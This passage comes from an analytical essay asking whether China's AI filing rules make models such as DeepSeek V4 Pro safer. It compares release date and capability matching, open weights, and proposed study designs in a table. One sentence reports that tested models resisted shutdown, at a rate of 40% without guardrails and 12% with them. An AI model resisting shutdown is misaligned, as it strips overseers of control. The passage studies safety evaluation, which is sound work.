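A poorer laboratory may skip some safety work. But xAI is well funded and also failed the index, so a company's priorities matter as well as its budget.

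The comparison also depends on whether models are matched by release date or by capability. DeepSeek V4 Pro came out around the same time as GPT-5.5 but performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months older. Comparing its safeguards with GPT-5.5's would show how the two countries' models differ at a given date, while comparing them with GPT-5's would show how much protection developers provided when their models reached the same level of capability. The second comparison is fairer to a developer that is behind, but methods for protecting models may have improved between the two releases.

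Open release may matter more than either, because the company can then no longer monitor misuse, repair safeguards or withdraw access, as AISI, the British institute, points out. In Concordia's tests of V4 Pro, guardrails cut the rate of shutdown resistance from 40% to 12%, but anyone running the downloaded weights can leave the guardrails off. However, the first report from Concordia's platform found that open-weight and closed models were similarly safe overall, except in biology, where open-weight models did notably worse. So openness probably explains only part of the gap.

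Something besides the filing rules seems to be making Chinese models safer. DeepSeek made V4 Pro much safer between April and August 2026, while the basic requirements standard stayed the same. The CAC may have toughened its unpublished tests, but DeepSeek could equally have been responding to customers, foreign criticism or European law. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. When Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights in August, a specialist told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly justifying such a delay on safety grounds.

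A defender of the rules could argue that the rules created the staff, filters and habits that made these improvements possible. This is plausible for misuse, but political testing may equally have taken time away from work on dangerous requests. The available evaluations can't distinguish between these effects.

### Comparisons that could isolate the rules

Some studies could separate the effect of regulation from the other causes.

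| Comparison | What it would show | Main weakness | Has anyone published it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of equally direct political and dangerous requests, in Chinese and foreign models | Whether Chinese models are unusually cautious only about politics | Developers may care about the two subjects for other reasons | Partly; the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation used unlike tests |
| One model on its Chinese service and from its weights abroad | What filters for the Chinese public add | Misses changes the rules caused in training | None known for dangerous requests |
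| Chinese and foreign open-weight models of equal age and capability | How much of the gap remains without differences in openness or progress | Companies still differ in money and priorities | None known for safeguards |
| One model before and after its developer prepares it for filing | What filing changes in the model itself | Needs the developer's help | None known |
| Chinese and foreign models before and after a new Chinese test on weapons | What that test achieves | Other events may affect the two countries differently | Not possible until China adopts one |

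Existing research comes close to some of these. CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall capability, but used the pair to compare prices. Its 2025 evaluation included OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, but the headline results combine it with closed American models. Concordia's comparison for V4 Pro included no foreign open-weight model.

Any well-equipped laboratory could compare a Chinese service with the downloaded model. *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines censorship at the level of the service, and a similar study could include requests about weapons. Testers would have to use the public app as well as the API. Pan and Xu found that Ernie Bot's website sometimes cuts off a conversation and erases it from the user's history, which their main tests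 couldn't detect. If the Chinese service blocked many more dangerous requests than the downloaded model, the filters would be protecting people in China but not those running the weights abroad.

If the CAC began requiring a weapons test, comparing models before and after the change would give the clearest evidence of whether the rules make them safer. Suppose Chinese models refused 60% of a fixed set of dangerous requests before the change and 85% afterwards, while similar foreign models went from 60% to 70%. About 10 points of the Chinese improvement would probably have happened anyway, and the remaining 15 could be the effect of the rule. Researchers would need to collect the first results before the CAC announced the test, since developers would start preparing for it at once.

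A foreign government could ask a Chinese developer for versions of a model from before and after its preparation for filing, and could make this a condition of admitting the model to its market. If both versions gave equally useful help with making a nerve agent, the filing process would not have reduced that danger.
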